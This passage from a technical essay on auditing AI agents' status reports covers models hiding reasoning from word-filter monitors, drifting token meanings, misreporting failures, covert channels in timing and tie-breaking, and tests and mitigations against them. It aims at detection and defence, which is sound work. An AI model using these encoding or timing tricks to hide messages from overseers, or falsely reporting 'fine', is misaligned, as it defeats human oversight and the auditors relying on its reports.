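Confessions are also separate from the task's reward partly because of their timing. They come after the task is over, so an admission can't reduce what the task earned. But when the agent reports "rule broken" at step 31, the task stops and the agent forfeits the remaining points, even if a separate judge rewards the report. During training, a designer could let the run continue after such a report and only record it. The designer could also have the agent repeat its status reports after the task ends and reward the second set for honesty.

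*Split Personality Training* separates reporting from the task by training an honest persona in added weights. Developers switch these weights off while the main model works, so training them cannot change how the main model behaves. Confessions train the same weights that do the task, which could in principle reduce performance.

### When "nothing wrong" is hard to check

Critics object that the path-of-least-resistance argument applies only when a model is choosing between a true admission and a lie the judge may notice. A false report of "nothing wrong" gives the judge no evidence to check, so the judge has to search the whole answer to refute it, which can be as hard as grading the answer.

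The strength of the objection depends on two probabilities. Let d be the chance that the judge detects a false denial, and a the chance that it accepts a true admission. If the judge gives one point for a report it believes, honesty pays when

a > 1 − d.

In the 50% example, d is 0.5 and a true admission needs to convince the judge only half the time. If the judge detects one false denial in a hundred, the admission has to convince it more than 99% of the time. An admission of subtle tampering might not convince the judge that often because the judge doesn't understand it. A model could also admit a few trivial faults and leave out the serious one.

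Supporters reply that the model would have to know which lies will succeed. As long as it can't predict the judge well, admitting the fault is safer. Developers can make prediction harder by giving the judge more computing time than the model had, and they can heavily penalize any omission discovered later. They can also plant opportunities to cheat, so that they know what the correct report is even when the model hides a breach well. Supporters hope that honesty learned on planted cases will extend to cases nobody planted.

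The reply is convincing for crude cheating by current models, but much less convincing for a model that can tell planted cases from real ones. Barak and colleagues also acknowledge that a model might answer honestly when asked about a fault but not mention faults nobody asked about.

The argument supports short status reports less than it supports confessions. "Rule broken" contains no explanation, but an auditor can see from its place in the log which step to inspect. That may be enough if the breach happened in one step, but it helps little if the breach was spread over many ordinary actions. Most entries in the log are "fine", which gives the auditor nothing to start from. A designer can require the agent to store brief evidence with every "rule broken", but still needs independent checks on a sample of the "fine" steps.

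### Penalised reasoning that returned in another form

Developers sometimes respond to unwanted reasoning by penalising the words in which it appears. Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, tested what happens when the task still requires that reasoning. They trained small models with the reward

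r = task reward − penalty for forbidden words in the reasoning.

In one task, the model had to track which side of a coin was up through a series of flips. In the successful run, it replaced the forbidden words with something else. This is encoded reasoning, which the model can still use but a reader, here a simple word filter, can't decode.

Skaf and colleagues checked that the model was using the replacements. When they began its reasoning with a fixed replacement regardless of the coin's side, accuracy fell from 98% to about 55%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The same opening without a replacement left accuracy at 98%.

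In another task, about what characters in a story believe, the penalty applied to the characters' names. The model also began to disguise names it had never seen in training, so it had learned a general method rather than a list of substitutes.

The monitor in these experiments searched only for listed words, so a person or a language model might have understood the replacements easily. The result was also hard to produce. Skaf and colleagues introduced the penalties in stages, and only one of three final runs of the coin task succeeded within six hours.

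Later work supports the finding but narrows its scope. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* compares several ways of teaching models to hide content, including reinforcement learning. Models learned to encode their reasoning much more easily than to conceal it inside ordinary-looking text, and no one has yet observed such concealment in a production model. The paper classifies Skaf and colleagues' result as encoded reasoning, although they called it steganographic.

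All of this evidence concerns long written reasoning. A single status value can't hold a plan, but the coin task required the model to remember only one bit from step to step, and a column of status values that the agent can reread has room for that. No one appears to have tested whether training would ever lead a model to store the bit there.

A more ordinary form of the same pressure seems more likely. Suppose operators complain about too many warnings, and developers subtract a point for each "unsure". If the agent still benefits from help, it can get it by reporting "need help" on steps where "unsure" would have been accurate. The complaints stop, but the agent still needs help, and that need is now recorded inaccurately in the log. This pressure comes from penalizing all warnings instead of only inaccurate ones.

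### How a token can lose its published meaning

If the reward doesn't depend on whether a status value is accurate, a model can change what the value means without penalty. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove a general version of this for written reasoning. They measure drift as the relative entropy between human language and the model's output. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the reasoning can drift arbitrarily far without lowering the reward. Fine-tuning on fixed examples sets a limit on drift because the model has to stay close to those examples.

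The proof shows only what can happen, so Sullivan and Koller also trained three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on school maths problems. They asked other models to guess each final answer from part of the reasoning. Llama's and Gemma's reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning, but for Qwen there was almost no difference. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and most of its improvement came from learning to stop after giving an answer.

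Copies of Llama and Gemma that had the same training but different random seeds were also worse at following one another's reasoning than fine-tuned copies were. In one Llama model's reasoning, the cost of a dog had come to mean the cost of grooming it. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift occurs mainly when a model has to discover new behaviour. This might apply to an agent learning an unfamiliar status scheme, but they did not test one.

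The argument applies to short tokens more surely than the measurements do. If an agent and a controller model train together on a reward for finished tasks, any other way of matching the status values to meanings earns the same reward as the published one, provided both models use it. Only the models' initial knowledge of English favours the published meanings.

A rule-based controller prevents such swaps because it always fetches evidence when the agent reports "unsure". But the agent can still come to use "unsure" to request a lookup rather than to report its chance of error. Suppose the agent earns 10 points for a correct step and loses 0.5 for each lookup. On one step, it has a 30% chance of error that no lookup could reduce. It should report "unsure", but it scores half a point more by reporting "fine" and avoiding the lookup. On another step, the chance of error is only 10%, so it should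 report "fine". If a lookup would cut that chance to 2%, however, reporting "unsure" gains 0.8 points on average, which is more than the 0.5 lost for the lookup.

Both reports contradict the published threshold of one in five, yet they are the best choices for the task. A designer who only wants good decisions may accept this. *Joint Scoring Rules* describes a 2020 proposal by Oesterheld and Conitzer in which the expert chooses the action and is rewarded in proportion to how well it turns out. But an auditor who reads a log of such reports as a record of how uncertain the model was will be misled.

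Work on newly learned words shows how far a word's effect on a model can differ from what people expect. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added a new word to Gemma 3 4B and trained only that word's internal representation, so that when a prompt used the word to describe the answer it wanted, the model replied with a single sentence. When they asked the model for synonyms for it, one of its suggestions was "lack".

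The phrase "Give me a lack answer" means nothing to a person, but adding it to requests shortened Gemma's answers from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8 and reduced the median for another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call words like "lack" machine-only synonyms. The models' longer descriptions of new words were often but not always accurate. One new word made the model use "like" about as often as the training examples did, but the model's own description of that word produced only 32% of the effect. Asking a model what its status tokens mean is therefore a useful but incomplete check.

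The new words appeared only in requests, never in the model's output. Hewitt and colleagues also trained the words on chosen examples rather than through task success. Their study shows that a word can have a working meaning people wouldn't guess, but not that a status token will drift when a model emits it under reinforcement learning.

The closest observation comes from Guo and colleagues, who found that marker training changed the model's internal representations of the tokens in "uncertain" more than those of random tokens. This could happen even if the marker kept its published meaning, since the model had to learn a new use for the word. Their reward also depended on whether the marker matched the correctness of the answer, which ties the marker to the truth in a way that rewarding task success alone does not. A designer can keep that tie by basing part of the reward on agreement with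 checked outcomes and by continuing to fine-tune on correctly labelled reports, but only tests on the finished model can show whether the marker has kept its meaning.

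## Testing reports for missing warnings and hidden content

A finished model can omit warnings it should give or hide content in accurate warnings, and these faults need different tests.

| Test | What it needs | What a bad result looks like | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Tasks with known outcomes, and random audits of silent runs | Errors or breaches marked "fine" | Whether accurate reports also carry a hidden message |
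| Leakage | Secrets that the tester sets, and the true state of each step | A program guesses the secret better with the log than without it | Codes that the program failed to learn |
| Effect on readers | A suspected reader, and an equally able one without the code | The suspected reader gains more from the log | Effects on decisions that nobody tested |
| Substitution | Runs that the tester can replay, with steps where two reports are equally true | Later behaviour depends on which report the agent sent | Whether the agent chose the report in order to cause the change |

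### Comparing reports with the truth

Reports can be accurate overall and still be useless. If 1% of steps are bad, an agent that always reports "fine" is right 99% of the time but never flags a bad step. A tester should therefore measure the share of bad steps the agent flags and, separately, the share of good steps it flags. Both measurements require steps that the tester already knows to be good or bad.

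One way to test reports is to use tasks with checkable answers. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) used a puzzle in which the model must combine four numbers to reach a target. A program can check every answer, so the researchers knew about every failure. They distinguished failures the model admitted, failures after which it stopped without comment, and failures it presented as successes. Across 20 training runs of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, false claims of success made up between 9% and 28% of failures. In a status log, a silent failure and a false claim could both appear as "fine", so a tester also has to read the work itself.

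Testers can also plant faults. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, fine-tuned eight copies of one model. Seven had a hidden behaviour, such as adding a poisonous ingredient to fish recipes, and the eighth was a control. The success rate of an earlier method for making models describe their hidden behaviour ranged from 0% to 100%. Where it failed, more than 95% of its answers described a behaviour the model did not have.

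A good result on one kind of planted breach is therefore weak evidence about other kinds, so a tester should plant several. The control is also needed to measure how often the model reports a breach that didn't happen. An agent that sends "rule broken" for the wrong reason still counts as correct. Kutsyk and Zieliński could see this failure in full sentences, but it isn't visible in a four-value report.

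### Auditing silent runs

Planted faults cover only what someone thought to plant. To estimate how often real breaches go unreported, auditors have to examine runs in which the agent reported nothing wrong, and they have to pick those runs at random. Suppose a share r of silent runs contain a missed breach. The chance that n random audits find none is

(1 − r)ⁿ.

If the rate of missed breaches were 1%, the chance of finding none in 299 random audits would be just under 5%. Auditors who find none in 299 audits can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. To say the same after finding one missed breach, they need 473 audits, and after finding two, they need 628. To lower the bound to 0.1%, they need 2,995 audits with no missed breaches.

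With a breach rate just below the 1% bound, an operator with 100,000 silent runs a month could still miss almost 1,000 breaches a month. If the true rate is 0.1%, 299 audits have only about a 26% chance of finding a breach. The 1% bound also assumes that auditors recognise every breach. If they recognise only 80% of them, a clean result supports a bound of 1.25% rather than 1%.

Collections of past incidents can't replace random audits, because they leave out failures that nobody has discovered. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of silent failures in one agent system over eight weeks, points out that its collection contains only failures that were eventually discovered.

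Auditors also need the raw records. In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) simulated a supply chain run by six agents, planted a defect at one of the first five links and asked an auditor model where it had entered. Each agent's report could name a suspected origin. With GPT-4.1 Mini as the agents, in 59.5% of the episodes analysed no agent named the true origin. In those episodes, the auditor identified the origin 4.1% of the time from the agents' reports and 60.3% of the time from the raw documents. Guessing randomly among the five links would have been right 20% of the time.

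Most of the harm to the auditor's accuracy came from the clause naming the suspected origin. When Arslan deleted that clause and left the rest of each report unchanged, the auditor's accuracy in episodes where the agents were wrong rose from 4.1% to 45.2%. Deleting it also helped stronger auditors. On a sample of these episodes, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 5.0% to 28.1%, and Claude Sonnet 5's from 13.5% to 52.5%. When the agents were right, the clause helped, and deleting it lowered the original auditor's accuracy from 70.5% to 55.7%.

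A sensible way to audit status logs is to have the auditor judge each step from the raw records before seeing what the agent reported. A column of "fine" entries is also a set of conclusions, and Arslan's auditor tended to follow the agents' conclusions. It correctly made no allegation in any of the 7,996 episodes with no defect and no alarm. But when a GPT-4.1 Mini agent raised a false alarm in an episode without a defect, the auditor blamed an innocent party 34.4% of the time.

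### Comparing reports with internal measurements

An audit can show that a report was false, but not whether the model had the information to report accurately. A probe, the small classifier of internal activity that Guo and colleagues combined with their marker, can help determine whether it did. The tester needs access to the model's internal activity and labelled examples to train the probe. A step where the probe detects the problem but the agent reports "fine" is a bad result.

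In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) tested how far models' internal signals and statements can diverge. They gave small models multi-step arithmetic problems and secretly replaced an earlier answer with a wrong one. In all five set-ups, a probe could tell corrupted problems from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98, where 0.5 is chance. It still scored above 0.91 on types of error it had not seen in training, so it had learned more than the features of particular mistakes.

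The models' words revealed almost none of this. The four set-ups without extended reasoning each produced 258 outputs, none of which expressed doubt. When the researchers required a confidence score, the models gave only two different scores, and answers with high scores were wrong about as often as answers with low ones.

The same probe did no better than chance at predicting whether the final answer would be wrong, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53. A model can encode that something in its context is off without encoding whether it will recover. If the published meaning of "unsure" is that a step has at least a one-in-five chance of being wrong, the tester has to train the probe on that meaning, because a probe for corrupted input measures something else.

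A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe detects. When Goel and colleagues had the models redo the corrupted step, the probe's alarm rate fell from 96–100% to 32–39%, but accuracy did not improve to match. If a probe detects a breach that the agent reports as "fine", the information was present in the model. Changing the reward for reports can then help show whether the false report was gaming. If the probe detects nothing, honest error becomes more likely, although a different probe might have detected the breach.

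### Trying to predict what the log should not reveal

Truth tests cannot find an agent that sends secrets through accurate reports. For that, a tester chooses a fact that the log should not reveal, such as whether a customer is in debt, and trains a program to guess it from the reports. The tester should assign the fact at random in simulated tasks, so that it has no natural connection with the work. The measure of success is the decoder advantage:

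decoder advantage = accuracy with the log and the true states − accuracy with the true states alone.

The true states have to be in both terms because even an accurate log can reveal facts indirectly. Suppose customers in debt have messier accounts, so that 30 of 100 steps on their accounts are truly doubtful, compared with 10 of 100 on other accounts. A program that guesses "in debt" whenever it sees "unsure", and "not in debt" otherwise, is right in 30 + 90 = 120 of 200 cases, or 60%. A program that sees only the true states can also reach 60%, so the decoder advantage is zero, as it should be for an agent that only reported accurately.

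Testers can also estimate the mutual information between reports and secrets in bits, but small samples produce bits out of nothing. In a limited sample, some reports will coincide with some secrets more often than others by luck, and the estimate counts every coincidence as information. If R reports and S secret values are independent, the estimate from N samples still averages about

(R − 1)(S − 1) / (2N ln 2).

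With four reports, four secret values and 200 samples, the estimated leak for an agent that leaks nothing averages 9 / 277, or about 0.03 bits. One such test in twenty will show more than 0.06 bits. A tester who multiplied the average by 50 steps would wrongly conclude that the agent leaks 1.6 bits per task.

A real signal can be just as small. If an agent encodes a yes-or-no secret on borderline steps but picks the matching word only 60% of the time, a program that can decode the words beats chance by 10 percentage points on those steps. That signal carries 0.029 bits. Collecting more data reduces the false reading, and so does testing for fewer possible values. With two reports and two secret values, the false reading from 200 samples drops to about 0.004 bits. Holding the true state fixed increases the false reading because it splits the sample. If all four reports and all four secret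 values occur in each of four true states, the false reading grows to about 0.13 bits.

A permutation test corrects for this. The tester shuffles the secrets among tasks with similar true states, which breaks any real connection with the logs, and computes the mutual information again. Repeating this 1,000 times shows the range of values that chance alone produces, so the tester can check whether the original figure is unusually high. The tester has to shuffle secrets between whole tasks because reports within a task are not independent.

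*Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) combines such shuffles with control episodes that involve no hidden coordination. It sets the detector's alarm threshold at the score that only a chosen share of control episodes exceed, for example 1%. The paper proposes a design but has no measured results yet, and its result tables hold placeholder numbers. For a status log, a tester can create controls by running the same tasks without giving the agent the secret, so the agent's reports cannot depend on it.

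A program that looks at one report at a time can miss a simple code. Suppose an agent picks a value at random for one borderline step, then reports the same value on a second borderline step to send a 0 or a different value to send a 1. Each report alone carries no information about the secret, but the two together reveal it. The tester should therefore train some programs on whole logs, including the times of the reports, and measure their advantage on tasks not used for training. A clean result applies only to codes that those programs could learn. A tester who tries 20 secrets, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, should expect about one false alarm even if the agent is clean.

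### Measuring what a reader gains

The leakage test checks whether a tester's program can read the log. Anwar and colleagues instead measure how much a suspected reader gains from a message, compared with an equally able reader who does not know the code. They call the suspected reader the receiver and the other the sentinel. Both answer the same question with and without the message.

The measure builds on usable information, which is the improvement in a reader's decisions that a message makes possible. An encrypted letter contains a great deal of information, but none of it is usable to someone without the key. If U is a reader's best average score on the question, the usable information is

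I = U(with the message) − U(without the message),

and the steganographic gap is

gap = I(receiver) − I(sentinel).

Suppose the message raises the receiver's accuracy from 50% to 80% and the sentinel's from 50% to 55%. The receiver gains 30 points and the sentinel 5, so the gap is 25 points. Dividing the gap by the receiver's gain gives the normalised gap, 25 / 30 = 0.83, so 83% of the information usable to the receiver was unavailable to the sentinel. Subtracting the starting scores corrects for how well each reader does without the message. If the sentinel had started at 45% instead of 50%, the gap would be 20 points, even though both readers' final scores would be the same. The subtraction doesn't correct for how well each reader can use the message's open content.

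This approach does not require a sample of normal messages, which an auditor of a trained agent may not have. It can also detect a code that leaves the distribution of messages unchanged, if the code helps the receiver make better decisions.

Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on hidden content they created. In the simplest test, they showed the receiver its own reasoning in plain text and gave the sentinel a version with a growing share of the words in a simple cipher. When the two models were equal, the normalised gap rose from 0 to 1 as the share of enciphered words rose from none to all.

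They also trained models to use code words in Skaf and colleagues' coin task. One model used two words, such as "Sun" for heads, and another used four. When the four-word model read its own reasoning, its accuracy rose by 52 points. The normalised gap was 0.92 with a sentinel that had learned no code words and 0.29 with the two-word model as sentinel. With the two-word model as receiver and a sentinel trained on the same task without code words, the gap was 0.70. The sentinel lacked two code words in both of the last two pairings, but the gaps differed, so counting unknown code words would have been a poor substitute for measuring what the sentinel could do.

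The gap also depends on the question. It was near zero when the sentinel was asked for the answer to a maths problem, because the cipher left digits unchanged and the sentinel could still work out the answer from them. For the same texts, the gap was large when the question was whether the writer had mentioned being evaluated. A sentinel with more time to reason closed part of the gap by working out the cipher.

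A report can leak information even when the gap between the receiver and the sentinel is zero. In a test with loan applications, Anwar and colleagues trained a model to write summaries with a negative tone for English applicants and a positive tone for Welsh ones. The receiver and the sentinel both predicted the loan decision with about 88% accuracy, because anyone can read tone. The summaries should not have carried information this way, but the code was public. A status log could have the same result if it used an obvious good-to-bad scale to convey how much a customer owes. The tester should therefore check the sentinel's own gain as well as the gap.

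### Why rewriting a message is a poor test

Another way to look for hidden content is to have a second model rewrite the text and see whether it becomes less useful. Anwar and colleagues describe a version Anthropic uses, which fine-tunes one copy of a model on the original reasoning and another on rewritten reasoning, then compares them. If the second copy does just as well, the original reasoning may have contained no hidden code, or the code may have survived the rewriting.

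Anwar and colleagues tested how often codes survive rewriting. They hid an applicant's nationality in loan summaries in six ways, and a trained reader recovered the intended decision from every original summary. The researchers then had a model rewrite the summaries, once with mild instructions and once with instructions to disrupt any possible code.

| Where the code was | Accuracy after mild rewriting | Accuracy after aggressive rewriting |
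|---|---|---|
| Upper or lower case headings | 100% | 61% |
| Numbers or dashes in lists | 96% | 74% |
| "Employment" or "job" | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive voice | 50% | 52% |
| Invented risk categories | 100% | 95% |
| Favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts | 100% | 100% |

Mild rewriting fully removed only the code based on active and passive voice. Aggressive rewriting weakened all the codes based on form and wording, but it also damaged the content of 16% of the summaries, for example by turning annual expenses into monthly ones. A loss of usefulness after rewriting can therefore come from this damage. Neither kind of rewriting did much against the codes in the last two rows, because their signal was in the meaning, which a faithful rewrite has to keep.

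A status value is closest to the last two rows. Replacing "unsure" with "not certain" does not affect the agent's decision to send that status. By contrast, the steganographic gap was positive for all six codes, ranging from 27 to 52 points. The researchers planted these codes through fine-tuning, and codes that arise on their own may be less robust.

### What the steganographic gap can miss

The sentinel has to match the receiver in everything except knowledge of the code. Anwar and colleagues give the example of a noisy signal with no hidden content. A competent reader gets 69% of yes-or-no questions right from it, while a poor reader who always gives the same answer gets 50%, so the 19-point gap comes entirely from the difference in ability. The same problem affected their own experiment with upper and lower case headings, where the unfamiliar style of the summaries confused the sentinel.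 When the sentinel rewrote the summaries in its own style before answering, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%, and the gap shrank from 52 points to about 35.

Two theorems in the paper show that the gap can be zero even when a message has hidden content. The first applies when the receiver lacks context. Suppose the secret is a yes-or-no answer, and the sender reverses it on days when a certain server is busy. A receiver who can decode the message but doesn't know about the server learns nothing, so the test finds no gap. In real use, the receiver can see the server and learns the answer. A model's awareness of being tested could play the same role as the server.

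The second theorem states that, for any finite list of test questions, a sender can hide content that is irrelevant to all of them but helps answer a question outside the list. Adding questions can only reduce what a sender can hide, because the hidden content must be irrelevant to the new questions too. A tester should start with questions about the secrets whose loss would do the most harm.

The tester must also be able to replay the message safely, and the receiver must act on it during the test rather than weeks later. A receiver that deliberately underperforms can make the gap look smaller.

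Anwar and colleagues worked with long written texts. The following adaptation for status reports seems natural but is untested. The receiver and the sentinel both try to answer a question that the log should not help with. The receiver is the suspected program, with its memory of earlier tasks. The sentinel is an equally able model that gets the same log and the published meanings, but no past logs and no feedback.

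A sentinel with the same weights as the receiver may be able to read the hidden code. The tester can prevent this by editing the sentinel's log. Wherever two reports were equally true, the tester replaces the one the agent sent with a fixed one, so that the sentinel receives only the published meaning. A copy of the receiver can then serve as the sentinel, which makes their abilities equal. To do this, the tester must know at which steps two reports were equally true.

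The raw gap is more informative than the normalised one in this adaptation. If the published meanings reveal nothing about a customer's debt, the sentinel gains nothing, and the normalised gap is 1 whether the receiver gains 2 points or 40.

### Swapping and moving reports

A substitution test changes only the report. The tester replays a run up to a step where two reports are equally true, inserts one in some replays and the other in the rest, and compares what happens next. The tester can also change when a report is sent, for example by moving a request for help from step 20 to step 21 when it is equally justified at both. If only the published meaning of a report affects later behaviour, that behaviour should stay about the same.

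Skaf and colleagues' fixed replacement word and Theron's artificial confidence ratings were similar interventions in longer texts.

Suppose the agent that handles payments reads the status log. At 200 borderline steps, it delays the customer's payment in 12% of replays with "fine" and in 31% with "unsure". That would be a bad result, because both reports are true and the agent has no instruction to use them. The tester also needs to repeat the replays without changing anything, because a model that samples its output will vary from run to run. If the delay rate ranges from 8% to 16% across sets of unchanged replays, a difference between 12% and 14% means little.

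The controller searches for evidence after a report of "unsure" but not after "fine", so swapping the words also changes what the agent knows in the next step. To isolate the effect of the word, the tester has to supply the same evidence in both versions.

Models react to details that carry no message, so a change in behaviour doesn't prove that a code exists. Feng and colleagues found that inserting the paragraph break that usually came before an admission made their model admit failure more often and more consistently. Adding a message that the answer had been found incorrect did not further improve consistency. To distinguish a code from this sensitivity, the tester can use the leakage test to check whether the agent's choice of report depends on the secret, and can also check whether the reader's reaction fits the secret. If both are true, the log is carrying the secret to a reader that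 acts on it, whatever the reason.

If swapping a report doesn't change the reader's behaviour, that is also weak evidence that the report has no hidden content. An agent may repeat each hidden bit in three reports, with the reader going by the majority, so swapping one report has no effect when all three agree. The tester can swap several at once, but the number of combinations to test grows quickly.

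### Why a clean result does not prove absence

An agent could pass all four tests and still send a signal. For example, it could always report truthfully but use its borderline steps to send a secret only when a rare phrase appears in the task. The audits would find no missed breach because there is none. The leakage program, the sentinel and the substitution test could detect the signal only if the phrase appeared during testing. If the phrase appears in one task in 10,000, a test of 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing it.

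Random audits put an upper limit on the rate of missed breaches in the kind of runs that the auditors sampled. The other tests can rule out a signal above a certain size, but only for the secrets, readers and codes that the tester tried. Adding more varied tests rules out more possibilities but also produces more false alarms. If four independent tests each have a 5% false-alarm rate, at least one will flag a clean agent about 19% of the time, so a tester should repeat a failed test on new data before drawing a conclusion.

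These limits apply to one trained model. Feng and colleagues trained 20 copies of a model, changing only the random seed, which affects the order of the training problems and the sampling of answers. Each copy solved between 34% and 49% of the test problems and admitted between 26% and 90% of its failures.

Even smaller changes had large effects. In six runs with the same seed, Feng and colleagues changed only how the hardware grouped its calculations, which alters the rounding of numbers. The share of admitted failures ranged from 19% to 85%. In another test, they resumed training ten times from the same halfway point, with different random sampling each time. The share ranged from 11% to 88%, the widest spread in eight tests of this kind.

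The reward in these experiments depended only on solving the problem, so it did nothing to preserve the habit of admitting failure. A status report that training rewards for accuracy may be more stable. In a related experiment, the researchers taught the model to begin with a polite phrase whenever the prompt contained a certain marker, and 19 of 20 copies still followed the rule perfectly at the end of training. But a model can recognise a marker in the prompt much more easily than its own mistake. Smaller experiments with the Gemma and Phi models also did not show such a large spread.

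A developer cannot tell from a stable task score whether the reports have changed. After retraining, 299 clean audits of the previous version no longer bound the rate of missed breaches, and the new version may use a code that the old one didn't. The tester has to run the tests again with new secrets and newly sampled runs. If developers train several versions and keep the one with the best test results, part of its lead will be luck, so they need to evaluate it on a separate set of tests that they didn't use to choose it.

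## Reducing the room for hidden signals

A tester can find a hidden signal only by trying the right secret and something close to the right code. Reducing the number of different logs an agent can produce limits every code, including codes nobody has thought of. Some ways of doing this have almost no drawbacks, but others slow the task down or withhold information that somebody needs.

### Changes that cost little

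The simplest change is to allow only a fixed set of values. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) proposed this for a question-answering system that might try to escape its confinement. The system could reply only from a list of approved answers, which in the extreme case would be just "yes" and "no". The agent's four status values carry at most two bits per step. A 20-token free-text note beside each value could hide another 23 bits, at the average of 1.15 bits per token that Gaure and colleagues measured in Llama 2. Without the note, the helper can't tell from "need help" what the problem is, so the agent may still have to write an explanation to a record that only auditors can read.

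Next, the designer can require a report at the end of every step. If the agent could skip reports, silence would act as a fifth value, and the ceiling for 50 steps would rise from 100 bits to 116. The controller has to treat a missing report as a fault, or the agent can still use silence as a signal. This rule delays the news when something goes wrong early in a long step. A tool for reporting a breach at any moment, limited to one call per task, avoids the delay but lets the agent send up to 5.7 more bits.

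Accepting only one format reduces usefulness even less. In an example from *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents*, a message has three fields for action, priority and status, and the sender can write the action as either "report" or "notify". The fields can go in six orders and the action has two wordings, so the same content has 12 forms, which can carry 3.6 bits. Software that accepts only one order and one wording removes all 3.6 bits.

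*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) tests such a filter as part of a monitor for agents' outgoing messages. Metere works for Enclawed, whose software includes the monitor. The test programs hid random bits in ordinary messages, and Metere measured the mutual information between the hidden and recovered bits. Sorting the fields into a fixed order left no measurable signal. Codes based on spacing or synonyms kept their full capacity when the monitor only logged messages, but their capacity fell to zero when it rewrote or blocked them. These results cover only the codes that Metere wrote for the test, with 20 trials each.

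The designer can also keep token probabilities out of the log. The controller can still compare the exact confidence score with its threshold and record only "confident" or "unconfident", which cuts the ceiling on hidden information from 6.7 bits per report to one. Operators then can't test a different threshold on old logs.

### Fixed release times

Reports limited to a fixed set of values in a fixed format can still carry a signal in their timing. When Metere rounded the sending times of messages to a regular grid, about a fifth of the timing channel stayed open. Releasing messages at a constant rate closed the channel but delayed the messages. One bit always remains, because an agent can choose whether to send anything.

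Random delays are a poor substitute for a fixed schedule. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, studied servers that store their work on texts they have already processed. If a second customer sends the same text, the server skips that work and answers sooner, which reveals that someone else has sent it. They measured an attacker's advantage, which is the chance of guessing "stored" when the text is stored minus the chance of guessing "stored" when it is not. On an idle server, random delays had to average 9 to 16 times the time difference they were hiding to cut the advantage to 0.1. If the same ratio held for status reports, hiding a two-second difference equally well would take an average delay of 18 to 32 seconds per report.

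Hiding only the faster answer's speed did not help either, because every request waiting behind it also finished sooner. Similarly, holding back a status report until its scheduled time hides little if the agent's next tool call goes out early.

Other partial measures have had limited success. *Whisper Leak* (2025) tested three defences against an attack that reads the size and timing of encrypted traffic from language models. The defences padded the text, sent tokens in batches or added dummy packets. They lowered the attacker's score by only 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points, from about 98%.

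A fixed schedule has to allow for the slowest steps. If steps average six seconds and none takes more than ten, the controller can release one report every ten seconds. An agent that has to wait for each release then needs 500 seconds for a 50-step task instead of 300. To avoid this delay, the controller can receive each report immediately while other readers get the whole log after the task ends. Those readers no longer see the intervals between reports, although they may still see how long the task took.

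### Settling ties between valid reports

In an earlier example, the agent revealed a customer's debt by choosing between "unsure" and "need help" when both were true. Requiring the agent to report the more serious of two true values removes that choice. However, this rule also sends some steps to a person or a stronger model when a lookup would have been enough.

Vague lines, such as the one-in-five line behind the ten borderline steps, are harder to deal with. A rule such as "when in doubt, report unsure" leaves the agent to decide when it is in doubt. Adding a "borderline" value would create two vague lines, one on each side of it.

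Something other than the agent has to decide what is recorded for these steps. For example, a second model could estimate the chance of error, and software could record "unsure" whenever that estimate is between 15% and 25%, whatever the agent reported. If this covers all ten steps, the hidden capacity at a 2% error rate falls from about 18 bits per task to 8.7. The agent would have reported "unsure" on about half of those steps anyway, so the rule adds about five lookups per task, plus the second model's computing time.

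The random draw that picks each token also allows several valid outputs, and someone who has tampered with the server could use this to leak data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes fixing the seed, a number that determines all the random draws, and having a separate server check whether the model would have produced the same tokens. On a model with 30 billion parameters, this reduced the amount of data a tampered server could leak to less than 0.5% of what it could leak otherwise. Some leakage remains possible because rounding differences between machines can change a token even when the seed is the same.

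Rinberg and colleagues say that their method does not protect against a model that leaks as part of its intended behaviour. If an agent has learned in training to report "unsure" for customers in debt, the second server will reproduce the signal and confirm it as correct.

### Passing on less to each reader

The controller has to receive each status as the agent sends it, because an agent that needs help at step 12 can't use help that arrives after step 50. Other readers may need only a summary.

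| What the reader receives | Possible messages | Ceiling in bits | What the reader loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 values in order | 4⁵⁰ | 100 | Nothing |
| The total for each of the four values | 23,426 | 14.5 | The step of every warning |
| The worst status in each block of ten steps | 1,024 | 10 | The exact step |
| The worst status and the first step where it occurred | 151 | 7.2 | All other warnings |
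| The worst status only | 4 | 2 | The step and the number of warnings |

The second row counts the ways to divide 50 steps among four values, which is (53 × 52 × 51) / 6 = 23,426.

Summaries also reduce how much hidden information an agent can send without making any false report. The ten borderline steps carry ten bits in a full log. A reader who receives only totals can work out how many of the ten the agent marked "unsure", a number with 11 possible values, or about 3.5 bits. If the reader receives only the worst status, the ten steps carry one bit when all the other steps were "fine", and none when any other step was "unsure" or worse.

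However, totals do not show the step at which the agent needed help. A task with 47 "fine", two "unsure" and one "need help" looks the same whether the agent got stuck at step 2 or step 49, so anyone repairing the work has to search all of it. Adding the first step with the worst status solves this, but raises the ceiling from 2 bits to 7.2.

A designer can control who receives each summary by labeling each piece of data with its permitted readers. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) applies this method to agents. Data derived from two sources may go only to readers who are allowed to see both. Under this rule, an agent that has read customers' accounts cannot send even the word "fine" to a payment agent that must not see those accounts.

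The paper also ranks types of output by how much information they can carry, so that a policy can make an exception for a yes-or-no answer, which carries at most one bit. But 50 such answers can carry 50 bits, so a designer has to add them up. The guarantee does not cover timing or what a reader can infer from the order of the agent's tool calls.

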